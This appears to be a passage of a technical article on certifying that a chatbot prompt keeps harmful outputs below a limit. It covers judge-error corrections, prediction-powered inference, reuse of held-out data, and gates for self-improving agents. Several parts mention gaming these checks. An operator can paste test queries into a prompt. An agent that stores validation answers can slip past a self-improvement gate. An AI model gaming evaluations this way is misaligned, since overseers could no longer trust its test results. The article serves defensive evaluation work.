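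The certificate that Zollo and colleagues obtained for their chatbot likewise concerns Detoxify's scores, not readers' opinions. Two toxicity scores for the same text can differ considerably. Chen and colleagues, who calibrated a filter for tail risk, used the original Detoxify as a stand-in for human raters, and its scores had rank correlations of 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78 with those of three retrained versions. Retraining also pushed scores towards the low end, which understated the toxicity of the worst outputs. Chen and colleagues created this mismatch on purpose, so their results show that a skewed classifier can hide the most toxic outputs, but don't measure how far a typical classifier departs from people's judgments.

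### Correcting for misses and false alarms

Two numbers describe the errors of a yes-or-no classifier. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it leaves alone. If the true rate is r, then

share flagged = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r).

Solving for r gives

r = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

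In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published this correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' outputs.

False alarms raise the flagged share, so they make harmful outputs look more common than they are. If the classifier above also flagged 1% of harmless outputs, a flagged share of 1.5% would mean a true rate of only about 0.7%. False alarms can therefore make a certificate harder to get but, unlike misses, can't make it false. An operator who doesn't know the specificity can still get a valid bound on the true rate by dividing her bound on the flagged share by the sensitivity.

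She still has to estimate the sensitivity from outputs that people have graded, and few of those will be harmful. Suppose people grade 1,000 random outputs and find 20 harmful, of which the classifier flagged 14. The exact binomial lower bound on the sensitivity is then 46%, with a 2.5% chance of error. If the classifier has graded enough other outputs to certify a flagged share of at most 1.5%, also with a 2.5% chance of error, her bound on the true rate is 1.5%/0.46, or about 3.3%. The 1,000 human grades alone would have given her a tighter bound of 2.9% at the same overall δ of 5%.

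*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses certification directly and offers a less wasteful test. The operator uses the estimated sensitivity and specificity to convert her limit on the true rate into a limit on the flagged share. She then subtracts a margin for sampling error in the flagged share, the sensitivity and the specificity.

Suppose the limit is 25% and people grade 100 outputs, 25 of them harmful. The classifier has an estimated sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95%, and it grades another 10,000 outputs. The limit converts to a flag rate of 26.3%, and the margin at δ = 5% is 4.0 points, so she certifies the prompt if the classifier flags fewer than 22.2% of outputs, which corresponds to an estimated true rate of about 20%. With only the 100 human grades and the same kind of approximation, she could certify the prompt only up to an estimated rate of about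 18%. Almost all of the margin comes from uncertainty about the classifier's error rates, so grading another 10,000 outputs by machine would help little.

In experiments on toxic comments, the test kept false certifications at the 5% level, and with good classifiers it certified more often than a test using human grades alone. Feng, Shen and colleagues claim a finite-sample guarantee in their abstract, but their theorem bounds the chance of a false certification by δ plus terms that vanish only as the samples grow. One term is proportional to one over the square root of the number of harmful outputs people have found. With 20 such outputs, it is 0.22 times an unspecified constant, so it could easily exceed a δ of 5%. They acknowledge that their approximations may be poor for rare failures and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds as a remedy.

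When harm is rare, a classifier is also less likely to improve on human grades alone. Lee and colleagues consider a classifier that is equally accurate on harmful and harmless outputs and can grade any number of them. If it is right 95% of the time, the corrected estimate is more precise than human grades alone only when the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. At 99% accuracy, the true rate must still be above 1%. They also tested seven language models on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two answers is better, and none was accurate enough to improve on human grades alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

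### When the errors depend on the prompt

An operator with 20 prompts can measure the classifier's sensitivity once and use it for all of them only if the classifier makes the same errors under every prompt.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared a judge's accuracy on answers from two models, measured as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, Mistral Large as the judge scored 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. Using one correction for both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. On mathematics questions, the two scores were closer, at 0.52 and 0.40. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found an average error of 4.3 percentage points, and a maximum of 13.1, when judges compared pairs of AI agents. However, only 10 of the 90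 comparisons gave statistically clear evidence that a judge's error rates differed between the two agents.

Those studies varied the model, not the prompt, and mostly measured correctness. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) is closer to an operator's problem because it tested safety classifiers on outputs that a language model had rewritten in other styles. Rewriting the outputs as stories raised the miss rates of three classifiers by 12, 20 and 24 percentage points, although people's judgments hardly changed. A system prompt that asks for stories, or for a warm and courteous tone, could have the same effect. A courteous tone reduces harm if the harm is rudeness, but it doesn't make instructions for building a weapon any less usable.

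Suppose three prompts each produce harmful outputs at a true rate of 3%. The classifier catches 90% of them under the blunt first prompt, 70% under the second and 50% under the polite third. It therefore flags 2.7%, 2.1% and 1.5% of outputs, so with enough queries only the polite prompt is certified as meeting a 2% limit. An operator who chooses the prompt with the lowest flagged rate chooses the one under which the classifier misses the most harmful outputs.

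This differs from the sampling luck behind the best of 200 drafts. Testing on fresh queries would show that a draft's low score was luck, but the polite prompt will score 1.5% on fresh queries too. A Bonferroni correction doesn't help either, because the classifier's scores really are lower for this prompt. The more prompts she tries, the more likely she is to find one that the classifier scores too low, especially if a language model keeps rewriting the prompts to lower the score.

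Only grades from a more reliable source can reveal the problem. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes an audit in which the evaluator learns to convert cheap scores into trusted ones under one configuration, then checks a small trusted sample from each new configuration to see whether the converted scores are right on average. If they aren't, the evaluator has to recalibrate or report no figure. On 4,961 Chatbot Arena queries, the conversion stayed right on average for a configuration with a different prompt. For a configuration designed to be unhelpful, it overstated quality by 0.31. The trusted grades came from GPT-5, not from people. A small audit can also easily miss an error of one percentage point, which would be enough to break a 2% limit.

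### Prediction-powered inference

Instead of estimating the classifier's error rates, an operator can measure its average error under the prompt she wants to certify. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, which has three steps:

1. The classifier grades a large random sample of outputs, and the operator takes the average.
2. People grade a smaller random sample, which the classifier also grades. For each of these outputs, she subtracts the classifier's grade from the human one.
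3. She adds the average difference to the average from the first step.

Suppose the classifier flags 1.4% of 100,000 outputs. In a separate sample of 1,000, people find 20 harmful outputs, and the classifier flags 14 of those and nothing else. The human rate in the sample is 0.6 percentage points higher than the classifier's, so the corrected estimate is 1.4% plus 0.6%, or 2.0%. This calculation adds the classifier's average on the large set and subtracts its average on the sample, so its bias cancels whatever the cause. The human-graded outputs must come from the same traffic and the same prompt, so an operator with several prompts needs human grades for each.

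The method needs fewer human grades when the differences vary less than the human grades do. In the example, the variance is about 0.006 for the differences and about 0.020 for the human grades. With 100,000 machine grades, about 310 human grades therefore give an estimate as precise as 1,000 human grades alone.

For rare harm, the variance of yes-or-no grades is roughly the harmful-output rate, and the variance of the differences is roughly the share of outputs on which the classifier and people disagree. The classifier therefore helps only if it disagrees with people less often than harm occurs. If the classifier in the example also flagged 2% of harmless outputs, it would disagree with people on about 2.6% of outputs. The operator would then do better to ignore it, even though it would be right more than 97% of the time.

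A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the machine grades by a weight between 0 and 1 in both steps. A weight of 0 uses only the human grades, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. With a weight of about 0.4, even the classifier with 2% false alarms reduces the number of human grades needed by a little over a quarter. The operator has to estimate the best weight. A poor choice makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as she doesn't use the same human grades to choose the weight.

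*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that in large samples, prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates than the correction from sensitivity and specificity. Feng, Shen and colleagues found that prediction-powered inference usually certified more often than their own test, but they prefer theirs because it shows the operator how the classifier errs. Lee and colleagues point out that error rates can also stay correct when the amount of harm changes. If harm doubles and the classifier still misses 30% of it, the sensitivity is still correct, but the average difference of 0.6 points should now be 1.2.

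*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes evalstats, an open-source package that operators can use to correct averages, intervals and comparisons with a random human-graded sample.

### R-AutoEval+

A corrected estimate still needs a margin for sampling error before it can serve as a certificate, and many of the usual margins are only approximate. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (Park, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) introduces R-AutoEval+, which combines prediction-powered inference with betting to give a guarantee that holds at any sample size.

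The operator pairs each human-graded output with several machine-graded ones, say ten. Each group gives one corrected loss,

w × (average machine grade of the ten) + human grade − w × (machine grade of the same output),

where w is the weight on the classifier. Its average is the true risk for any w, so she can bet on it as she would on an ordinary loss.

She doesn't know the best weight beforehand, so she divides her starting wealth among ten pots, which have weights evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and bet separately. She certifies the prompt when their combined wealth reaches 1/δ, and the usual betting guarantee holds however bad the classifier is. Pots with useful weights grow fastest and soon hold most of the wealth. In a simulation with a risk of 10% and a limit of 12%, the wealth concentrated near a weight of 0.9 when the classifier agreed with people 99% of the time, near 0.5 at 90% agreement,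 and near 0 at 70%.

Park and colleagues also prove that, when δ is small enough, R-AutoEval+ needs no more human grades on average than either using human grades alone or relying fully on the classifier, and fewer if the classifier is accurate enough. At δ = 5%, splitting the wealth can increase the number of human grades needed. If only the human-grades pot grows, it starts with a tenth of the wealth and must reach 20 by itself. With a limit of 2% and a stake of 0.5, that takes 533 harmless outputs, compared with 302 without splitting.

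When the limit is low, using a classifier can also increase the number of human grades needed. At full weight the corrected loss can range from −1 to 2, so the operator must roughly halve her largest stake to keep her wealth from becoming negative. With a limit of 2%, she would then need 299 human grades even if the classifier were perfect and found no harm, compared with 149 using people alone. The pots with lower weights allow larger stakes, which offsets part of this increase.

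One experiment looked for the shortest prompt template that met an accuracy target on a set of simple language tasks. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote 25 templates for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Park and colleagues also used the larger model as the automatic evaluator, comparing its answers with the smaller model's. They used 200 questions with known answers and 1,800 with machine answers, and divided δ = 10% among the 25 templates. Averaged over 100 runs, R-AutoEval+ chose shorter templates than either a method that used only human data or one that relied fully on the evaluator. This held whether the evaluator had seen one worked example or seven, and every method met the target.

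Park and colleagues set the accuracy target to the strictest one at which the full-reliance method could certify a template, whereas an operator must fix her limit in advance. They could also use the same 200 correct answers for all 25 templates, because a question's correct answer doesn't depend on the template. Harm has to be graded output by output, so an operator would need people to grade 200 outputs under each prompt, or 5,000 in all. She could instead use the classifier to shortlist prompts and have people grade fresh outputs from only those prompts.

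### When people disagree

All these corrections depend on the human grade being correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a fixed rule for settling disagreements. Feng, Shen and colleagues list disagreement about safety as an open problem for their method.

The rule for combining graders' judgments can determine whether a prompt passes. Suppose three people grade each of 1,000 outputs. All three call 10 outputs harmful, exactly two call another 8 harmful, and only one calls a further 22 harmful.

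| An output counts as harmful if | Harmful outputs in 1,000 | Certified at 2% with δ = 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| all three graders say so | 10 | yes |
| at least two say so | 18 | no |
| at least one says so | 40 | no |

The operator could also average the three grades, which gives a mean loss of about 2.3%. Chen and colleagues suggest averaging the ratings in the toxicity dataset they used to retrain Detoxify, which has up to ten graders per comment. An average can give the same loss to an output that mildly bothers everyone and one that a few people find intolerable. If those few belong to the group that the output insults, the majority may be the wrong people to judge it.

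Testing more queries would make each figure in the table more precise, but it would not bring the figures closer together, because they measure different things. Adding graders would show how opinions are split, but not how many graders must object for an output to count as harmful. Chen and colleagues note that a sentence with a toxicity score of 0.85 could be very toxic at work and acceptable in a historical study. Before seeing the results, the operator has to decide who grades the outputs, what instructions the graders get and how to combine their grades. If she switched from the majority rule to the unanimous one after finding 18 harmful outputs, she would get her certificate by changing the definition of harm.

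## What must be exchangeable when operators write prompts deliberately?

An operator chooses the words of a system prompt to get a certain behaviour and changes them when she dislikes the results. For a prompt she has tested, this doesn't conflict with the assumption of exchangeable data, because the assumption is about queries. The calibration queries must be exchangeable with the queries that arrive later or, for the high-probability guarantee, both must be independent draws from the same traffic. Similarly, researchers running a clinical trial choose the drug deliberately but need a fair sample of patients.

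The operator's choices still matter if the calibration set influences how she words the prompt, or if she deploys a prompt that nobody has tested.

| How the prompt came about | What must be exchangeable | What the guarantee costs |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, fixed in advance | old and new queries | nothing extra |
| A list of prompts, fixed in advance | old and new queries | a correction for the length of the list |
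| A prompt revised after seeing results | old and new queries, given the revised prompt | fresh queries, secrecy or a much wider margin |
| A prompt never tested | the prompts themselves | many tested prompts |

### Prompts fixed in advance

A prompt counts as fixed in advance if the calibration set had no influence on it. An operator can write her prompt even after a colleague has drawn the calibration queries, provided she knows nothing about them or their results. She can also learn from old traffic, complaints and earlier tests, as long as the calibration queries are a separate random draw.

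Under this condition, a dishonest operator has no statistical advantage over an honest one. Suppose she writes a prompt meant to cause harm on 5% of queries. The chance that it produces 12 or fewer harmful outputs on 1,000 random queries, and so passes at a 2% limit, is less than one in a billion. She could still target harms that the judge misses, but that is a problem with the loss, not the sampling.

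An operator who can see the test queries beforehand can easily cheat. She could paste all 1,000 into the prompt and tell the model to refuse each of them. The prompt would then produce no harmful outputs in the test but cause as much harm as before on all other queries. She could do this without having seen any outputs.

The same condition applies to a list of prompts as a whole. Farzaneh and Simeone allow any search method to produce the candidates, so the list could come from a language model, an automatic optimiser or an opponent. If the list was complete before the calibration set influenced it, Learn then Test with a correction such as Bonferroni covers every prompt on it.

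### Why revising a prompt breaks the proof

Suppose an operator's prompt produces 30 harmful outputs on her 1,000 calibration queries. She reads all 30 and adds a line to the prompt for each, telling the model how to handle that request. She then runs the new prompt on the same 1,000 queries, and the judge finds no harmful outputs. The exact binomial method would give her an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of harmful outputs.

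If the 30 outputs came from one kind of query, such as requests to play a villain, her changes may have fixed the problem for every query of that kind. But if they came from 30 unrelated, unusual queries, each line she added may help with only one query in many thousands, and the rate on new traffic could still be close to 3%. The old queries give the same result in both cases, so she can't use them to find out which case she is in.

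The binomial calculation assumes that the prompt is fixed and the queries are then drawn independently of it. Here the prompt depends on the queries. If one of the 30 had been different, she would have written a different line. The revised prompt is therefore tailored to the old queries but not to new ones, so under it the losses on old queries are no longer exchangeable with the losses on new ones.

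Counting the revision as a second prompt and applying Bonferroni doesn't repair the proof, because the revised prompt wasn't on any list when she drew the queries. She would have to count every prompt she might have written if the results had been different. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) describes such choices as an implicit multiple-comparisons problem that ordinary significance levels don't account for. It also notes that even a single round of adaptation can make a sample average badly wrong.

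Kaggle runs data analysis competitions in which participants submit models, see their scores on a fixed test set and submit again. At the end, the organisers score the best entries on a second test set that nobody has used. Comparing the two sets of scores frequently reveals significant overfitting to the first test set.

### Fresh queries and reserved queries

The standard remedy is to draw fresh queries after each revision. The revised prompt is then fixed before the new queries are drawn, so the operator may read every old output. Ten rounds of 1,000 queries would require 10,000 graded outputs.

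Fresh queries remove the bias from reading old results, but an operator who keeps trying may still get a pass by luck. Suppose ten revisions all have a true rate just above 2%. Each has a chance of just under 4% of passing on its own 1,000 queries, so the chance that at least one passes is about 32%. If she intends to continue until a prompt passes, she should divide δ among the rounds. Even without knowing how many rounds there will be, she can assign half of δ to the first test, a quarter to the second and so on, because these shares never add up to more than δ.

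It is more efficient for the operator to split the queries once, at the start, as she could when choosing among 200 drafts. She can read one part and revise her prompt as much as she likes, then test the final prompt once on the reserved part at the full δ.

If the final prompt fails, the operator will want to read the failures, fix them and test again on the same reserved queries, which would turn those queries into development data. Dwork and colleagues observe that people often reuse test data in this way because new data are expensive.

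### Limiting what the operator learns

An operator can safely reuse a reserved set if each test reveals very little about it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how to bound the increase in failure probability. If everything she has learned from the set fits into k bits, she can have arrived at no more than 2ᵏ different prompts. Adding up their failure probabilities gives at most 2ᵏ times the probability for a single prompt chosen in advance.

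Suppose a colleague keeps 1,000 reserved queries secret, tests each new prompt on them and tells the operator only whether it passed. The operator may continue after a pass, perhaps to find a more helpful prompt, so either answer can lead to another prompt. There is one possible prompt in the first round, two in the second and four in the third, for a total of 1,023 over ten rounds. If a δ of 5% is divided by 1,023, a prompt passes at a 2% limit only if it produces at most four harmful outputs on the 1,000 queries.

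If she commits to stopping at the first pass, she needs a much smaller correction. Every answer before the last must then be "fail", so there is only one possible prompt in each round and ten in total. Dividing δ by ten allows nine harmful outputs. She would need the same correction if she used fresh queries in each of the ten rounds. The secret set therefore requires only a tenth as many queries, but she can't read any of the outputs.

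The colleague has to report only whether the prompt passed or failed, which reveals at most one bit per round. The number of harmful outputs can take 1,001 values, so reporting it could reveal up to about ten bits. A remark such as "it failed, but mostly on medical questions" also reveals more than one bit.

Dwork and colleagues also describe Thresholdout, an algorithm that can answer far more questions. The analyst works freely on a training set but can consult the reserved set only through the algorithm. If a result is similar on both sets, Thresholdout only confirms this. If the results differ, it returns a value with random noise added. The method relies on differential privacy, which means that changing any single data point barely affects the probability of any answer. This prevents the analyst from fitting her work closely to particular points in the reserved set.

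Thresholdout can answer exponentially many questions in the size of the reserved set, provided that the analyst overfits only a limited number of times. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that this limit on overfitting is quadratic in the size of the set. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) gave the best sample sizes then known for this kind of adaptive analysis.

These methods are poorly suited to certifying rare harm with a few thousand queries. The simplest practical method in the 2014 paper adds independent noise to each answer. The sample size it needs grows with the square root of the number of questions and with the tolerated error raised to the power −2.5. For an error of one percentage point, the second factor alone is 100,000, and there is a further, unspecified constant. An operator with 1,000 reserved queries would do better to have a colleague run the tests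 on them and report only "pass" or "fail".

### Paying for every possible prompt

The operator can also read every output and reuse all her queries if she accepts a wider margin. Before seeing the data, she divides δ among all the prompts she could write. Each prompt p gets a fraction P(p) of δ, called its prior, and the fractions add up to at most 1. She then tests the prompt she ends up with at level δ × P(p). This is a Bonferroni correction with unequal shares over an enormous list of prompts, so it doesn't matter how she found the one she tests.

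With Hoeffding's inequality, the upper bound on the risk of prompt p becomes

average loss + √((ln(1/P(p)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The term ln(1/P(p)) is the penalty for the prompt, measured in nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). Suppose the prompt has 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000. If P is equal for all such prompts, the penalty for each is 50 × ln(50,000), or about 541 nats. With n = 1,000 and δ = 5%, the margin is 0.52.

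Dividing δ equally gives nearly all of it to gibberish. A language model's probabilities can serve as the prior instead, so that natural sentences get larger shares. If the prompt's negative log-probability averages 3 nats per token, it totals 150 nats and the margin falls to 0.28, which is still far too wide to certify a 2% limit. The last column of the table uses the exact binomial method instead.

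| Prompt | Price in nats | Hoeffding margin at n = 1,000 | Harmless outputs needed for a 2% limit, with none harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 0 | 0.04 | 149 |
| Fixed draft plus 10 new tokens at the end, 3 nats each | 30 | 0.13 | about 1,630 |
| 50 new tokens, 3 nats each | 150 | 0.28 | about 7,570 |
| 50 new tokens, equal shares | 541 | 0.52 | about 26,900 |

An operator who can draw 149 fresh queries would therefore do better to use them than to accept this method's penalty for 50 new tokens. The method is more reasonable for a small edit to a draft she had already settled on, because the penalty applies only to the edit. For a new prompt of several hundred tokens, the penalty would be very large.

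*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) computed bounds of this kind for image classifiers. The classifiers used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to give each image the label of the class whose short description fits it best. In some experiments, an automatic search built the descriptions one token at a time, choosing the token that most reduced the error on the training images. The prior came from LLaMA-7B, a language model.

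For handwritten descriptions of the classes in ImageNet, a collection of photographs, the bound on the error was 31.9% and the test error was 25.6%. With equal shares, the bound was 44.8%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the search found descriptions with a training error of 2.3%, a test error of 2.8% and a bound of 6.3%. These bounds are much tighter than earlier ones for neural networks, but the data sets are large, with more than a million training images in ImageNet.

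With only 20 images per class, the bound for CIFAR-10 rose to 63.4%. A correction was also much more necessary, because the search reached an error of 2.0% on those 200 images while the test error was 13.8%. Akinwande and colleagues conclude that prompt engineering overfits surprisingly little, and their results with full data sets support this. But for an operator with a strict limit, even the gap between 2.3% and 2.8% could make a certificate false.

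They also acknowledge that their bounds assume CLIP's image encoder never trained on the images used in the search, which they can't check because CLIP's training data aren't public. An operator who calibrates on a public benchmark has a similar problem, since the developer of her model may have trained it on the same queries.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried to make such bounds useful with a few hundred examples. They gave the language model a sentence about the task before using it to compute the probability of a prompt, which makes relevant prompts more probable and so reduces their penalty in the bound. In their task, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, decided whether online comments were hate speech. An automatic optimiser revised the prompt to minimise the bound itself, which favoured short and natural wording.

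The optimiser produced "Is this hate speech?", which had a complexity penalty of 17.4 nats. The bound on its error was 46.8%, with a 10% chance of failure, and the test error was 11.2%. When run to optimise only accuracy, it produced a long definition of hate speech with a penalty of 83.3 nats. The bound was 163%, which is uninformative because error can't exceed 100%, and the test error was 14.1%. Madras and colleagues warn that the confidence intervals for the test errors overlap, so the shorter prompt may not be better.

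A bound of 46.8% may be too high to be useful. If the short prompt had misclassified 18 of 160 fresh comments, the exact binomial method would have given an upper bound of about 15% at the same δ. Prior-weighted bounds help explain why prompts tuned on old data often work on new data. They are worth considering as certificates mainly when fresh data are unavailable.

### Agents that revise their own prompts

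Some AI agents improve themselves by repeatedly changing their own prompts, memory and tools. A program called a gate tests each change and keeps or rejects it. The gate usually reuses the same validation tasks in every round, and the agent learns from the results, so every later change depends on the tasks used to test it.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, propose a gate called TRUST for this situation. It compares each new version of the agent with the current one on the same tasks. For each task, let D be the new score minus the old one, and let Y = (1 + D)/2, which lies between 0 and 1. TRUST multiplies an imaginary wealth by

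1 + η(Y − u)/u,

where η is the stake and u is the average Y at which the bet is fair. The wealth is an e-value against the hypothesis that the new version is worse by ε or more. TRUST accepts the new version once the wealth reaches a threshold.

If all the tasks were new, the fair value u would be (1 − ε)/2. To account for reused tasks, TRUST raises u by β times the probability that the next task has appeared before, so an update needs better results to pass. Gao and colleagues set ε to 0.10 and β to 0.01, which makes u 0.45 if every task is new and 0.46 if every task is a repeat.

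The gate sets the threshold by spreading an error budget over all the rounds. With a budget of 30% and 30 rounds, an equal share for the first round is 1%, so the wealth must reach 100. The threshold falls after each accepted update, because the guarantee concerns the proportion of accepted updates that are bad. A language model allocates part of the remaining budget to each proposal, based on the proposal and its history. Poor allocations can waste the budget, but they don't affect the guarantee.

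The guarantee depends on an assumption about reused data. With these settings, any update that is truly worse by ten percentage points or more must still look worse by at least eight points, on average, on tasks the agent has seen before. Reuse can therefore make an update at the ten-point boundary look at most two points better than it is. Gao and colleagues choose β by hand and don't offer a way to estimate it from data. An agent that stored the answers to its validation tasks could easily violate the assumption, as could an operator who patched her prompt one harmful output at a time.

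The TRUST experiments covered question answering, reading comprehension and programming, with two language models and 30 rounds per run. When a gate accepted any update that improved the validation score, an average of 45.59% of the accepted updates failed to improve the score on 300 separate test examples. With TRUST, the average across the same six combinations of task and model was 2.78%. The average final gain was also slightly higher with TRUST, at 24.8 percentage points compared with 23.6.

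Much of this drop comes from using a statistical test at all. PACE, an earlier gate that tests each update by betting but has no error budget across rounds, averaged only about 1.1% inferior updates, but its final gain was lower than TRUST's in all six settings. Two gates that controlled the chance of even one false acceptance across all rounds accepted almost nothing. The correction for reuse also seems to matter. In one setting, the share of inferior updates was 23.3% without it, 10% at β = 0.01 and zero at β = 0.03, though each figure comes from a small number of runs.

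The theorem guarantees only that, on average, at most 30% of accepted updates make the agent worse by ten points or more, which is much weaker than the experimental results. Smaller losses don't count, and they could add up over many rounds. An operator with a 2% limit on harm couldn't accept this, since an update could raise her harmful-output rate from 1% to 10% without counting as an error. The experiments also measured task scores, not harm. An update that improves task scores may well cause more harm, so an operator would have to test the final version separately on reserved queries.

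### Prompts that nobody has tested

A company that provides a model to many operators may want to know how harmful the next operator's prompt will be before anyone has written it. It has no outputs from that prompt, so it must rely on other prompts. The prompts themselves must now be exchangeable.

Suppose the provider has measured the harmful-output rates of 99 operators' prompts, and the next prompt is exchangeable with them. By the rank argument, applied to prompts instead of queries, the probability that the next prompt has a higher rate than all 99 is at most 1/100.

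The provider may have thousands of outputs for each prompt, but it can't count them as independent evidence about a new prompt, just as an operator can't count repeated outputs for one query as independent evidence about a new query. If 1 prompt in 20 leads to harm on 40% of queries and the rest never do, a provider that tests ten prompts has a 60% chance of seeing no harm, even with 1,000 queries for each prompt.

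Distribution-free methods exist for data that come in groups like this. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, use the example of several observations on each of several patients. They separate predictions for a patient already in the data, who corresponds to a tested prompt, from predictions for a new patient, who corresponds to an untested prompt. For a new patient, one valid method is to draw one observation at random from each patient in the data and ignore the rest. These draws are independent, and the rank argument applies to them.

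For a provider, this means keeping one randomly drawn graded output per prompt. To set an upper limit on the loss for one output from a new prompt that holds with 95% probability, the provider needs at least 19 prompts, no matter how many outputs it has for each. Dunn and colleagues also repeat the random draw many times and average the p-values to use more of the data. The guaranteed maximum error rate is then twice the nominal rate, although in practice the actual error rate stays close to nominal.

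In *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) use all the observations at once. They assume hierarchical exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution stays the same when whole groups are shuffled and when observations are shuffled within a group. Their method gives the same total weight to each group, however many observations it contains, and to the worst possible value. With K calibration groups and no ties between groups, the coverage is at least the target and exceeds it by at most 2/(K + 1). With 99 prompts as the groups, that maximum excess is two percentage points, and collecting more outputs per prompt doesn't reduce it.

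By the same reasoning, a provider can use conformal risk control to set one filter for all its operators, treating the average loss under each prompt as a single observation. A 2% limit requires at least 49 prompts, even if the filter releases no harmful outputs for any of them. The limit applies to the average over operators, so it could still be met if 1 operator in 50 had a prompt whose every output was harmful.

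These guarantees depend on how the next operator chooses her prompt. Suppose she writes 100 drafts, exchangeable with the 99 tested prompts, and deploys the riskiest. Since all 199 prompts are exchangeable, the riskiest of them is one of hers with probability 100/199, or about one half.

| Drafts she chooses from | Chance that her riskiest draft is riskier than all 99 tested prompts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
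| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 91% |

She can also push the probability above 1% without wanting harm, by deploying the draft that refuses least or keeps users talking longest, if such drafts tend to be riskier. The tested prompts are a fair guide only if their authors chose them the same way.

A hostile operator doesn't have to draw her prompt from the usual distribution. She can write one that tells the model to comply with every request, and the probability that it is riskier than all 99 tested prompts could be 1. Testing more ordinary prompts wouldn't show how the model will respond to hers, and the theorem doesn't apply because her group isn't exchangeable with the others.

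A provider worried about hostile operators can test each prompt before it goes live, without assuming anything about who wrote it or why. The provider has to keep the test queries secret and adjust the test for repeated submissions, since an operator could otherwise keep sending new versions until one passed by luck. It also needs queries from that operator's own users, which may be hard to get before the product launches.

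## Does the bound hold when user traffic changes?

A certificate covers only the traffic from which the operator drew her calibration set. Suppose 1% of the queries to her chatbot are sensitive, such as questions about drugs, and 20% of these lead to harmful output. Of the other 99%, only 0.1% do. The harmful-output rate is

1% × 20% + 99% × 0.1% = 0.3%.

She runs her prompt on 10,000 queries, and the judge finds 30 harmful outputs. The exact binomial method gives an upper bound of 0.41% at δ = 5%, so she certifies the prompt at a limit of 0.5%.

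A few months later, sensitive queries make up 5% of her traffic. The model and the prompt are the same, and each query is as likely to lead to harm as before. But the overall rate of harm is now 5% × 20% + 95% × 0.1%, or 1.1%, more than twice her 0.5% limit. It passed that limit when sensitive queries reached about 2% of traffic.

The failure probability δ covers only the chance of drawing an unlucky calibration sample from the old traffic, and hers wasn't unlucky. A larger calibration set would only have estimated the old rate more precisely.

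### Kinds of change

In the example, users send the same kinds of query in new proportions. This is the easiest change to correct for because the calibration set already contains examples of each kind.

Users may also start sending kinds of queries that the calibration set lacks. If the operator begins allowing photo uploads, for instance, she has no graded outputs for queries with photos, so she has no basis for estimating how often those queries lead to harm.

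Attackers try to get harmful output and change their queries when they fail. Suppose one of them finds a wording that always works and posts it online. In the example, the rate would rise from 0.3% to 0.5% once that wording made up 0.2% of traffic. For a product that handles 50,000 queries a day, 0.2% of traffic is 100 queries a day.

The prompt can also change the traffic. A prompt that makes the chatbot a flirtatious companion will attract different users from one that makes it a bank's assistant, and a user's second message depends on the chatbot's first answer. An operator who replaces her prompt may therefore face different traffic from what she sampled, even if nothing else changes.

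### Measured changes in chatbot traffic

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify about a million messages from consumer accounts. The share unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025, while total traffic grew from 451 million messages a day to 2.6 billion. The shift came mainly from existing users changing how they used ChatGPT, not from new users with different habits, so an operator who watched only for new kinds of user could miss such a change.

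ChatGPT's users and their requests changed too. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that, among users whose names could be classified, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. Writing fell from 36% to 24% of messages and seeking information rose from 14% to 24%, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds* reports that multimedia messages grew from 2% to just over 7%. It also reports a spike in April 2025, which OpenAI caused by releasing a new image generator.

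These categories are broad, and none of the figures measure harm. A much smaller change can matter more if it affects the queries that lead to harm. In the example, an increase in sensitive queries from 1% to 2% of traffic would hardly show in a usage report, but it would bring the rate to the 0.5% limit.

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared the wording of queries directly. They used WildChat, a collection of a million queries that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for free access. They kept only the first message of each English conversation and compared samples of 1,000 using MAUVE, which measures the overlap between two collections of text on a scale from 0 to 1.

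| Samples compared | Average MAUVE score |
|---|---|
| Two random samples | 0.96 |
| Early and late adopters, or light and heavy users | 0.61 |
| Different periods | 0.54 |
| Different cities or states | 0.05 |

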